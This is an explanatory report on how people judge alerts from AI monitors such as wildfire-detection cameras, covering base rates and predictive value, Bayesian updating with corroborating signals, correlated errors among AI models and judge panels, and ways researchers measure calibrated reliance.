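# How People Judge Alerts from AI Monitors When Other Signals Agree

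## What is an AI monitor's alert, and what does it mean to trust one to the right degree?

An AI monitor is an automated system that watches something, such as a hillside, a hospital patient or another AI system, and sends an alert (also called a "flag" or "alarm") when it detects what looks like a problem. A person then has to decide whether to act on the alert, and can often consult other information, such as the raw data, a reading from another instrument or a colleague's opinion. Information that appears to support the alert is called a corroborating signal, whether or not it adds any evidence. Researchers don't yet know whether such signals help people tell true alerts from false ones or only make them follow alerts more often. Few studies have tested this with AI monitors, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of alarms and on AI advice.

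Wildfire detection is one example of the job in practice. ALERTCalifornia is a network of mountaintop cameras run by the University of California, San Diego, and AI software searches its images for smoke. KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*, a local television report, shows Teresa Babin-Lincoln, an intelligence officer in Riverside, looking at an image in which a small red box marks a possible smoke plume. It could be a fire, dust or a passing cloud. Staff like her zoom in, and they can also check other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and crews on the ground.

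Ignoring a real alert and acting on a false one can both do harm. One night in August 2023, a text message about a confirmed alert woke Scott Slumpff, a battalion chief with Cal Fire, the state's firefighting agency. Crews put the fire out when it was ten feet by ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023). Slumpff thought that without the alert it would probably have burned hundreds of acres by morning. False alerts are less dramatic, but they use up time and attention, as a RAND researcher points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026). In KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026), the head of one camera company recalls an early system that flagged a snow blower as smoke.

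### Why an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time

A monitor that either raises an alert or stays silent has four possible outcomes. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) takes them from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling signals from noise. When there is a problem, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no problem, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

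The hit rate is the share of real problems that set off an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Neither is what the person at the screen wants to know, which is how likely this alert is to be true. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, and it also depends on the base rate: how often the problem occurs among all the cases watched. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, note that it follows from Bayes' theorem:

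PPV = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a monitor with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 checks 10,000 cases, of which 1% are real problems. It catches 90 of the 100 problems, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, are therefore true. The monitor raises no alert in the other 9,415 cases, and it is correct in 9,405 of them. This share, here 99.9%, is the negative predictive value (NPV).

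Nothing about the monitor has to change for these figures to move. The base rate is enough:

| Base rate | Alerts that are true (PPV) | Silences that are correct (NPV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 90.5% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. At a base rate of 1%, this monitor classifies 95% of cases correctly, but a broken one that never raised an alert would get 99% right.

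A camera network probably belongs near the top of the table. ALERTCalifornia's system processes more than 7 million images a day, according to The Malibu Times' *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*. If, for illustration, it raised a false alert on one image in 100,000, it would produce at least 70 false alerts a day. The cameras picked up 1,668 fires in 2024, or fewer than five a day, according to GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*.

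Real figures for PPV are scarce. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2023 that in the first two months of Cal Fire's pilot, the software raised 128 alerts before anyone had called 911, and 77 of them were fires. That is a PPV of 60% for those alerts, and the software has had three years of feedback since. Wyoming Public Media's *AI wildfire detection cameras in Jackson act as modern fire towers* (2026) reports that the two new cameras in Jackson, Wyoming, had raised only one alert at the time. A fire official found it encouraging that the alert was for a real fire, but a monitor with a PPV of 60% would also get its first alert right more often than not.

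Misses are harder to count. Cal Fire's territory had 7,553 wildfires in 2024, so nearly 5,900 were discovered without the cameras. Many of these may not be software errors, since a camera cannot see through a mountain or to the bottom of a canyon.

Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the alert goes off. Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. A low threshold combined with a low base rate produces many false alerts. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half the alerts may be false.

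Laboratory experiments seldom reproduce how rare real problems are. Dixon and colleagues, Wickens and Colcombe, and Wiczorek and colleagues all included a problem in about half of their trials, because waiting for rare events takes a long time. Their participants encountered problems far more often than a fire dispatcher does, so the results may not fully carry over to settings where problems are rare.

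### Trustworthiness, trust and behaviour

People use the word "trust" for at least three things. The first is the monitor's trustworthiness, meaning how often its alerts are true and under what conditions it fails. The second is the person's attitude, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The third is what the person does about an alert, such as sending a fire engine or ignoring it.

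Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Someone whose trust barely changes when the PPV goes from 15% to 95% has poor resolution, even if their average trust is about right. For alerts, then, calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the alert is to be true.

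The reason for the trust matters too. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the view that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, an officer's trust would be unwarranted if he believed alerts because the red box looked precise, even if the alerts were good.

People's stated trust in a system does not always match how they use it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe operators who reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work manually. Others reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from recent research on AI advice that trust scores do not show whether people use the advice well. Under the definition they adopt, people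 use advice well when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will make few mistakes, but does not meet this definition because they accept correct and incorrect advice alike.

Even perfectly calibrated trust in an alert does not determine how to respond to it. A 15% chance of a wildfire is a good reason to look at another camera and might justify sending a crew, but it is a bad reason to evacuate a town.

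### Trusting the alert and trusting the silence

A monitor can mislead people by sounding a false alert or by staying silent when it should sound one, and people may trust its alerts and its silence to different degrees. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert as if it were true, from reliance, which is taking no action because no alert has sounded. Research on AI advice uses "reliance" for following advice of any kind, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's second response. As an example of this response, Cal Fire's intelligence chief said in 2023 that staff used to watch the screens constantly and now need to look up only when the AI has caught something.

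In principle, compliance with alerts should depend only on the PPV, and reliance on silence only on the NPV. With the monitor in the worked example, a person should doubt most alerts and hardly worry about silence.

In experiments, people do not keep their trust in a monitor's alerts separate from their trust in its silence. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. For one group, an automated aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a fault, so its silence always meant there was no fault. These students still steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even in the period before any alert could sound. The researchers attributed this to the students checking the gauge anyway. An aid that missed faults but gave no false alarms appeared to reduce only reliance on silence.

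Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among 60 students who searched blurred grids for the digit 3, with a red ("threat") or green ("no threat") cue before each grid. Making the green cue more or less accurate had no detectable effect on how far students followed the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students gave the green cue no weight, although it was right 90% of the time. With about 15 students in each condition, the study is weak evidence that the green cue's accuracy doesn't affect compliance with the red one. The finding that false alarms make people rely less on a monitor when it signals no threat is more convincing, because it appeared in two quite different tasks. Nobody is sure why this happens. False alarms may be easier to notice than misses, but these students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which counts against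 the simplest version of that idea.

Too many false alarms can also make people respond to alerts more slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less with a traffic alert when it became more prone to false alarms. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same when the false alarm rate varied. Some drop in compliance is good calibration, since people should believe an alert less when it is true less often. The drop is a failure when people discount alerts more than the PPV and the stakes justify.

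Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information themselves. Drnec and colleagues suggest that people often accept the machine's answer because doing so takes the least effort. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) gives the example of operators who trusted a Patriot missile system's targeting and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. Meyer found a milder form in an early laboratory experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students kept responding to warnings that carried no information until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the thing they were judging. A red box on a camera image also combines the two, although this experiment did not involve smoke or AI.

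Corroborating signals are tricky to assess because these two failures need opposite corrections. Anything that gets people to follow alerts more often will look like a success where they have been ignoring true ones, but it does harm where they have been accepting false ones.

### What can accompany an alert

A second signal adds evidence for an alert only if it appears more often with true alerts than with false ones. This test is enough to tell which common kinds of signal add evidence, but working out how much a signal should shift belief takes a calculation.

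Delivering the same alert in two ways provides no more evidence than delivering it in one. If one detector triggers both a siren and a flashing light, both go off whether the cause is a fire or a cloud of dust. The light may still be useful, because an alert is worthless if nobody notices it. Wickens and Colcombe explain that designers usually choose sound because it captures attention, although it somewhat disrupts whatever else the person is doing.

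A person can learn a good deal by checking the data behind an alert. When the software flagged possible smoke in an Arizona forest in March 2026, analysts looked at the image and ruled out cloud and dust before they passed the alert on. A person may also know things that the software does not use, such as where the local geothermal plant vents its steam. But the person and the software rely on the same image, so a dust cloud that looks just like smoke can fool both.

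A second detector is a better check when it fails for different reasons than the first. Two signals are independent when their errors are unrelated, given the true state of affairs. On a day with no fire, for example, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. A satellite that senses heat and a camera that looks for smoke are fairly close to independent, because dust can look like smoke but is not hot. A second camera running the same software is a weaker check, because dust can look like smoke from both angles. An operator may also count the same evidence twice. ALERTCalifornia's system already compares camera angles before it sends an alert, so an operator who finds the same plume on the other camera may learn nothing new.

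When one model reads two types of input, agreement between its readings can look like independent confirmation even if it doesn't make the model's advice more likely to be correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about used-car prices, the AI assessed each car from photos and from its written specifications. The advice was correct 75% of the time, both when the two assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Accuracy may depend on agreement in other systems, but their operators would have to check.

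A human opinion is strong evidence if the person formed it independently of the alert. In Jackson, a 911 call came in a minute after the camera's alert, presumably from someone who had seen the fire and knew nothing about the camera. A colleague who has already seen the red box is less independent, because the box may have persuaded them.

Finally, the monitor may state a probability. ALERTCalifornia says that its alerts come with a percentage of certainty and an estimated location. The percentage comes from the same system as the alert, so it isn't independent evidence, but it can separate strong alerts from weak ones. Alerts graded in this way are called likelihood alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, 30 of the 37 top-level alerts were true (81%), against 10 of the 21 middle-level ones (48%), a difference that a yes-or-no alert would have hidden. But the percentage is only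 as reliable as the model that produces it. Cancro and colleagues warn that high confidence means little when the input is unlike anything in the training data, which may once have been true of a snow blower on a mountain.

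## How much should a second signal change belief in an alert?

Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount a second signal should change belief in an alert, and that amount is the standard for judging how people react. People trust the agreement too much if their confidence rises by more than this, and make too little use of the second signal if it hardly changes.

### Updating the odds

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the cases with a problem to the cases without one. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the signal when there is a problem divided by the chance of seeing it when there isn't:

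new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The monitor in the earlier example flags 90% of real problems and 5% of harmless cases. Its alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so it raises the odds of a real problem from 1:99 to 18:99. As a probability, that is 18 ÷ (18 + 99), or about 15%, which matches the PPV from before.

Suppose a second monitor of the same quality checks the same case, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If it also flags the case, the odds rise by another factor of 18, to 324:99, a probability of about 77%. If it does not flag it, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. The odds then fall to about 1.9:99, a probability of about 2%, which is close to the 1% before either monitor ran.

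The base rate still matters after two alerts. If 0.1% of cases were real problems, the same two independent alerts would raise the probability of a real problem to just 24%.

Using the factor of 18 twice is valid only if the two monitors' errors are independent. In general, the second monitor's likelihood ratio has to come from the cases the first has already flagged. It is the share of the first monitor's hits that the second also flags, divided by the share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second also flags. An exact copy of the first monitor flags all of both, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%.

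Most real pairs probably fall in between. If the second monitor flags 95% of the first one's hits and 50% of its false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and agreement raises the probability of a hit only to about 26%. The table applies each case to the 585 alerts from the earlier example, of which 90 were hits and 495 were false alarms.

| Second monitor | Hits it also flags | False alarms it also flags | Probability if it flags | Probability if it is silent |
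|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | about 25 | 77% | 2% |
| Partly shared errors | about 86 | about 248 | 26% | 2% |
| Exact copy | 90 | 495 | 15% | never silent |

In this example, shared errors remove most of the value of agreement, but silence from the partly dependent monitor is still as good a reason to doubt the alert as silence from the independent one.

### Requiring both monitors to flag, or either

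Designers often combine two monitors into a single alert. They can require both to flag, which cuts false alarms, or let either one trigger the alert, which cuts misses. With independent errors, both monitors flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of real problems and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of harmless cases. At least one flags 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99 of real problems and 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975 of harmless cases. In 10,000 cases at a base rate of 1%, this gives:

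| Rule | Problems caught, out of 100 | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both must flag | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Either may flag | 99 | about 965 | 9% |

Requiring both signals removes 470 false alerts but misses nine more problems. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed problem does, and for wildfires it might well be a bad one.

Both rules work less well when the monitors make the same errors. If the two monitors overlap as in the middle case above and have the same overall accuracy, requiring both to flag a problem still leaves about 248 false alerts. Letting either one trigger the alert catches only 94 or 95 of the 100 problems, because the monitors tend to miss the same ones.

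A person who can see both results can respond according to how many monitors flagged, so they don't need to pick a rule. If the monitors are independent, the probability of a problem is 77% when both flag, 2% when only one does and about 0.01% when neither does.

### Where shared errors come from

Two signals can be dependent even if neither influences the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still err together because of a common cause, such as a misleading witness they all heard.

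For monitors, the most obvious common cause is a shared sensor. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that adding jurors averages out their individual misreadings but can't correct misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict levels off at the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose that 2% of harmless camera images contain dust that any observer would take for smoke. At a base rate of 1%, the PPV can't exceed about 34%, however many models examine the image and agree. A heat sensor could raise the PPV above that limit because it supplies different evidence.

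Running the same model twice adds very little. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents and found that two instances of one model both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Switching to a different model reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company had no further detectable effect. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models predicted individual voters' choices, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so repeating the question could correct very few errors.

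Different models can also share errors, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for models with the same architecture. It was also greater for more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two accurate monitors from different companies may therefore be less of a check on each other than they seem.

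Prompts and reference documents are another common cause. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes three AI agents that read the same specification while checking encryption software. All three misread the byte order in the same way, and a more capable agent starting with a fresh context caught the mistake. In the same project, agents unanimously rejected a real software flaw, and another agent later reinstated the finding by looking for a different way to trigger the flaw.

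### From two monitors to many

The classic argument for asking more advisers is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers. If every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the theorem to panels of AI models. Suppose there are K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. When they all agree, they are right with probability

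1 ÷ [1 + (q/p)^K]

Five advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be right in 98.6% of their unanimous verdicts, but that figure averages alerts and all-clears together. If only 1% of cases are real problems, most unanimous verdicts will be correct all-clears, and a unanimous alert will be true only about 41% of the time.

Under the same model, some disagreement is normal. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that a panel may be sharing errors if it splits less often than expected, after accounting for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

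How much is a panel worth if its errors do overlap? Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources can be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Researchers who study AI panels usually estimate that number with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

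Here n is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between two voters' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of votes from the variance of their average. Averaging n independent votes, each with variance v, reduces the variance to v/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of the average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n instead. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. It can't exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a thousand votes reduces the variance less than averaging two independent votes would.

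The derivation assumes that all the voters are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Real panels only approximate this.

### How correlated AI models' errors are

Most measurements come from language models that grade text or answer exam questions. These measurements are evidence about how AI models err, but they may not apply exactly to models that watch for rare problems.

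Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. A second method, which doesn't assume that all pairs of models are equally correlated, gave almost the same figure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

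Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the answers or the randomness of the models' outputs made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

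When all nine models agreed, they were still right more often, at 90.9% of the time compared with 63.1% for the majority answer when they disagreed. But it would be a mistake to treat a unanimous verdict as practically certain. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the models' errors had been independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation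 of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Pairs that combined a frontier model with an open-weight one had an error correlation of 0.07.

Results from other tasks are similar. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Under the formula, 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors in the answer key would also be counted as shared model errors, so the correlations may be somewhat too high.

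The effect on an alert can be larger than one would expect from the vote counts. If the errors of the two monitors in the worked example have one of these correlations, r, among both real problems and harmless cases, the chance that the second monitor repeats a false alarm is f + r(1 − f), where f is its overall false-alarm rate of 0.05. Replacing f with the hit rate gives the chance that it repeats a hit.

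| Error correlation | Where researchers measured it | False alarms the second monitor repeats | Probability when both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | independent errors, for comparison | 5% | 77% |
| 0.07 | a frontier and an open-weight judge | 12% | 59% |
| 0.21 | open-weight judges | 25% | 40% |
| 0.39 | nine judges from seven families | 42% | 29% |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok judges | 58% | 23% |
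| 1 | exact copy, for comparison | 100% | 15% |

At a correlation of 0.07, two votes are still worth about 1.9 independent votes by the formula, but the probability drops from 77% to 59%. False alarms are rare in this example, so two independent monitors would rarely raise one together. Even a slight tendency to err on the same cases therefore more than doubles the number of joint false alarms.

### What the average correlation leaves out

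Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. The *SynthAVE* panel had only 2.6 effective votes but did better than any of its individual judges. Kohli's nine models together did no better than the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

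*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the mismatch. Suppose all voters copy a common signal some of the time and vote independently the rest of the time. As the group gets larger, the effective number stops growing, but the majority vote keeps getting more accurate in the cases where voters act independently.

The average correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails together. If three monitors each raise 50 false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases, and every pair shares ten of them, those could be the same ten cases for all three monitors or a different ten for each pair. The pairwise correlations are identical, but the monitors raise ten unanimous false alarms in the first scenario and none in the second.

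Pairwise correlations can understate how often models all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems. A statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

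Agreement is much better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve the same problems separately. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 60 hard competition maths problems, where a mistaken calculation can end in almost any number. On a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, they all gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

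A plain alert is even worse in this respect because two monitors that are both wrong about a harmless case always agree. When alerts are more specific, false alarms can differ. Two smoke detectors marking the same spot on a hillside should count for more than two alerts somewhere in the same county.

High agreement between models also does not replace checking them against the truth. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the human experts' agreed answers.

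### When unanimity points to a fault

More agreement should sometimes make a person less confident. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical Roman pot that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of all pots come from workshops that added the element to their clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

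The first few positive results raise the probability that the pot is British, which peaks at about 95% after five. But an ordinary British pot should fail the test 30% of the time, so a long run of positives increasingly suggests that the clay was contaminated. After 20 positives in a row, the probability that the pot is British has fallen to about 62%, and it eventually returns to 50%.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police identity parades. They take witness error rates from an experiment and assume that 1% of parades are biased so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Confidence in guilt then peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned them to death. The rule makes statistical sense if unanimity suggests that something went wrong with the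 trial.

The same thing can happen with alerts. Suppose that in one case in 1,000, a common fault such as a bad software update makes every monitor flag whether or not there is a problem. The monitors are otherwise independent and as accurate as in the worked example. Two alerts now give a 70% probability of a problem instead of 77%. Three give 87%, compared with 98% if the fault is ignored. A fourth adds almost nothing, and with ten unanimous alerts the probability falls to 78%.

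How much weight this decline in confidence deserves depends on the assumptions. Gunn and colleagues chose their fault rates for illustration, and confidence falls only because the fault triggers agreement more reliably than a real problem does. If working monitors caught every real problem, confidence would level off instead. If the tests were still slightly informative on contaminated pots, confidence would dip and then rise as results accumulated. With only two or three monitors, the practical lesson is that a fault they share limits how much their agreement can prove. People seem to find such situations hard. *Too Good to Be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2026) reports that both individuals and groups performed poorly in an experiment where too much agreeing evidence could mislead.

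Votes alone can't show whether a unanimous panel is correct or shares a mistake, so *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes two further checks for unanimous medical answers from an AI model. The first compares the reasons given for each answer, on the theory that correct answers will cite the same mechanism, while shared errors will have different, invented justifications. The second searches for evidence against the answer and tests whether the agreement holds up against it.

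## How do researchers measure whether trust in alerts is calibrated?

Bayes' theorem gives the right degree of belief in an alert, but it is harder to find out how much people believe it. Researchers either ask people how much they trust a monitor or record what they do when it raises an alert. Many of these measures can't show calibration, because that requires comparing people's responses to true and false alerts, or comparing their estimates of the PPV with the real figure. Most of the measures come from research on AI advice, and a few come from research on alarms.

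### Asking people

The simplest method is a questionnaire. People rate their trust on a scale, often from 1 to 7, and researchers average the answers:

trust score = sum of ratings ÷ number of ratings

A score like this can show whether trust rises when a monitor improves, but not whether trust is too high or too low, because the scale has no fixed relation to the PPV. For example, someone who rates their trust at 5 out of 7 isn't claiming that five alerts in seven are true.

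Asking people how many alerts were true avoids this problem, because the answer is in the same units as the PPV:

perceived PPV = alerts the person believes were true ÷ all alerts they recall

calibration error = perceived PPV − actual PPV

Some questionnaires instead ask about intentions, which may not match what people later do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", meaning how willing people say they are to rely on the system for later tasks.

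### Counting responses

Three rates describe what people do:

compliance rate = alerts acted on ÷ all alerts

rate of reliance on silence = silences followed by no action ÷ all silences

cross-check rate = alerts checked before responding ÷ all alerts

A control room could calculate all three from its logs without knowing which alerts were true, so they can't show whether people act on the true ones. If a monitor's PPV is 60%, someone who acts on every true alert and no false ones has a compliance rate of 60%, but so does someone who acts on a random 60% of the alerts.

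A high cross-check rate is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that people distrust the alerts or only that checking is easy and mistakes have serious consequences. Cross-checks also change the meaning of compliance, since a person who looks at the raw data and then acts may be trusting the data more than the alert. Some studies don't record what people looked at. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment on used-car prices, did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments on each trial, so it cannot distinguish people who ignored a disagreement from people who never noticed it.

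### When trust ratings and behaviour come apart

In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) compared trust ratings, perceived PPV and response rates in one alarm experiment. Fifty-six people worked in a simulated chemical plant where a red light warned of a faulty container. The light's PPV was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants could not check the containers, so they decided from experience whether to click "repair", while a second task competed for their time. They learned how reliable the light was in a practice round of 100 containers, where a sound followed each wrong response.

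Participants estimated the PPV fairly well, although their estimates were too low at 70% and 90% and too high at 10%. They also responded to more alarms when the PPV was higher. But their trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 50% and higher at both extremes. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mostly reflected how predictable the alarm was, and an alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten is more predictable than one that is wrong half the time.

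Perceived PPV predicted response rates directly (a correlation of 0.65), and trust did not account for the link. Trust had a correlation of only 0.35 with response rates. These results did not support the usual theory that people see that an alarm is reliable, come to trust it and therefore respond to it.

This small study had ten to twelve people in each group and used a single rating of trust in the alarms. Standard mediation tests also model relationships as straight lines, so this one was unlikely to detect a role for trust ratings that fell and then rose. Wiczorek and Manzey cite one earlier study that also found little evidence of mediation and others that found a close link between trust and responses. They think trust may matter more where people can compare an alarm with the raw data and learn how the system works.

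The experiment also shows why a compliance rate equal to the PPV is the wrong target. At the lower PPVs, people responded to roughly the share of alarms that they believed were true, which is called probability matching. This is a poor strategy even when people judge the PPV accurately and so look well calibrated. Participants won two points for a right response and lost two for a wrong one. At a PPV of 30%, ignoring every alarm would have been right 70% of the time, while responding to a random 30% of them would have been right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

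### Comparing answers before and after advice

Most studies of AI advice ask people for an answer, show them the advice and then let them change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two basic measures for this design:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the advice ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with it

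The agreement fraction includes people who would have given the same answer without any advice. The switch fraction leaves them out, so it is a better measure of influence. But neither depends on whether the advice was right.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of measures in 2023 that do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their definitions case by case. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people rightly adopt advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which they rightly keep their own answer:

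RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Every alert signals a problem, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) cover only cases in which the person first saw no problem. Among these cases, RAIR is the share of true alerts that changed the person's mind, and RSR is the share of false alerts that didn't.

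Either figure can mislead on its own. Suppose an operator first dismisses 80 images that contain real fires and 20 that don't. The monitor flags all 100, and the operator then accepts 60 of the true alerts and 15 of the false ones. The operator has accepted 75% of the alerts in both groups, so the RAIR is a good-looking 0.75 but the RSR is only 0.25. For yes-or-no decisions, RAIR and RSR add up to 1 when a person can't tell right advice from wrong, so only a total above 1 is evidence that they can.

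*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports the equivalent of both rates across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They also kept 66% of their wrong answers, so the 80% is weak evidence of vigilance. The two rates total 1.14, which suggests that people were mostly reluctant to change their minds.

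One drawback of RAIR and RSR for research on alerts is that they require people to give an answer before seeing the alert, when a monitor is often meant to spare people from looking at every case. For some datasets, Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people who saw advice with others who didn't. If 60% of people without an alert think an image is harmless, and 45% of people with one do, the alert has changed the minds of about a quarter of those who would have dismissed the image (15 ÷ 60). This group estimate can't show which individuals changed their minds.

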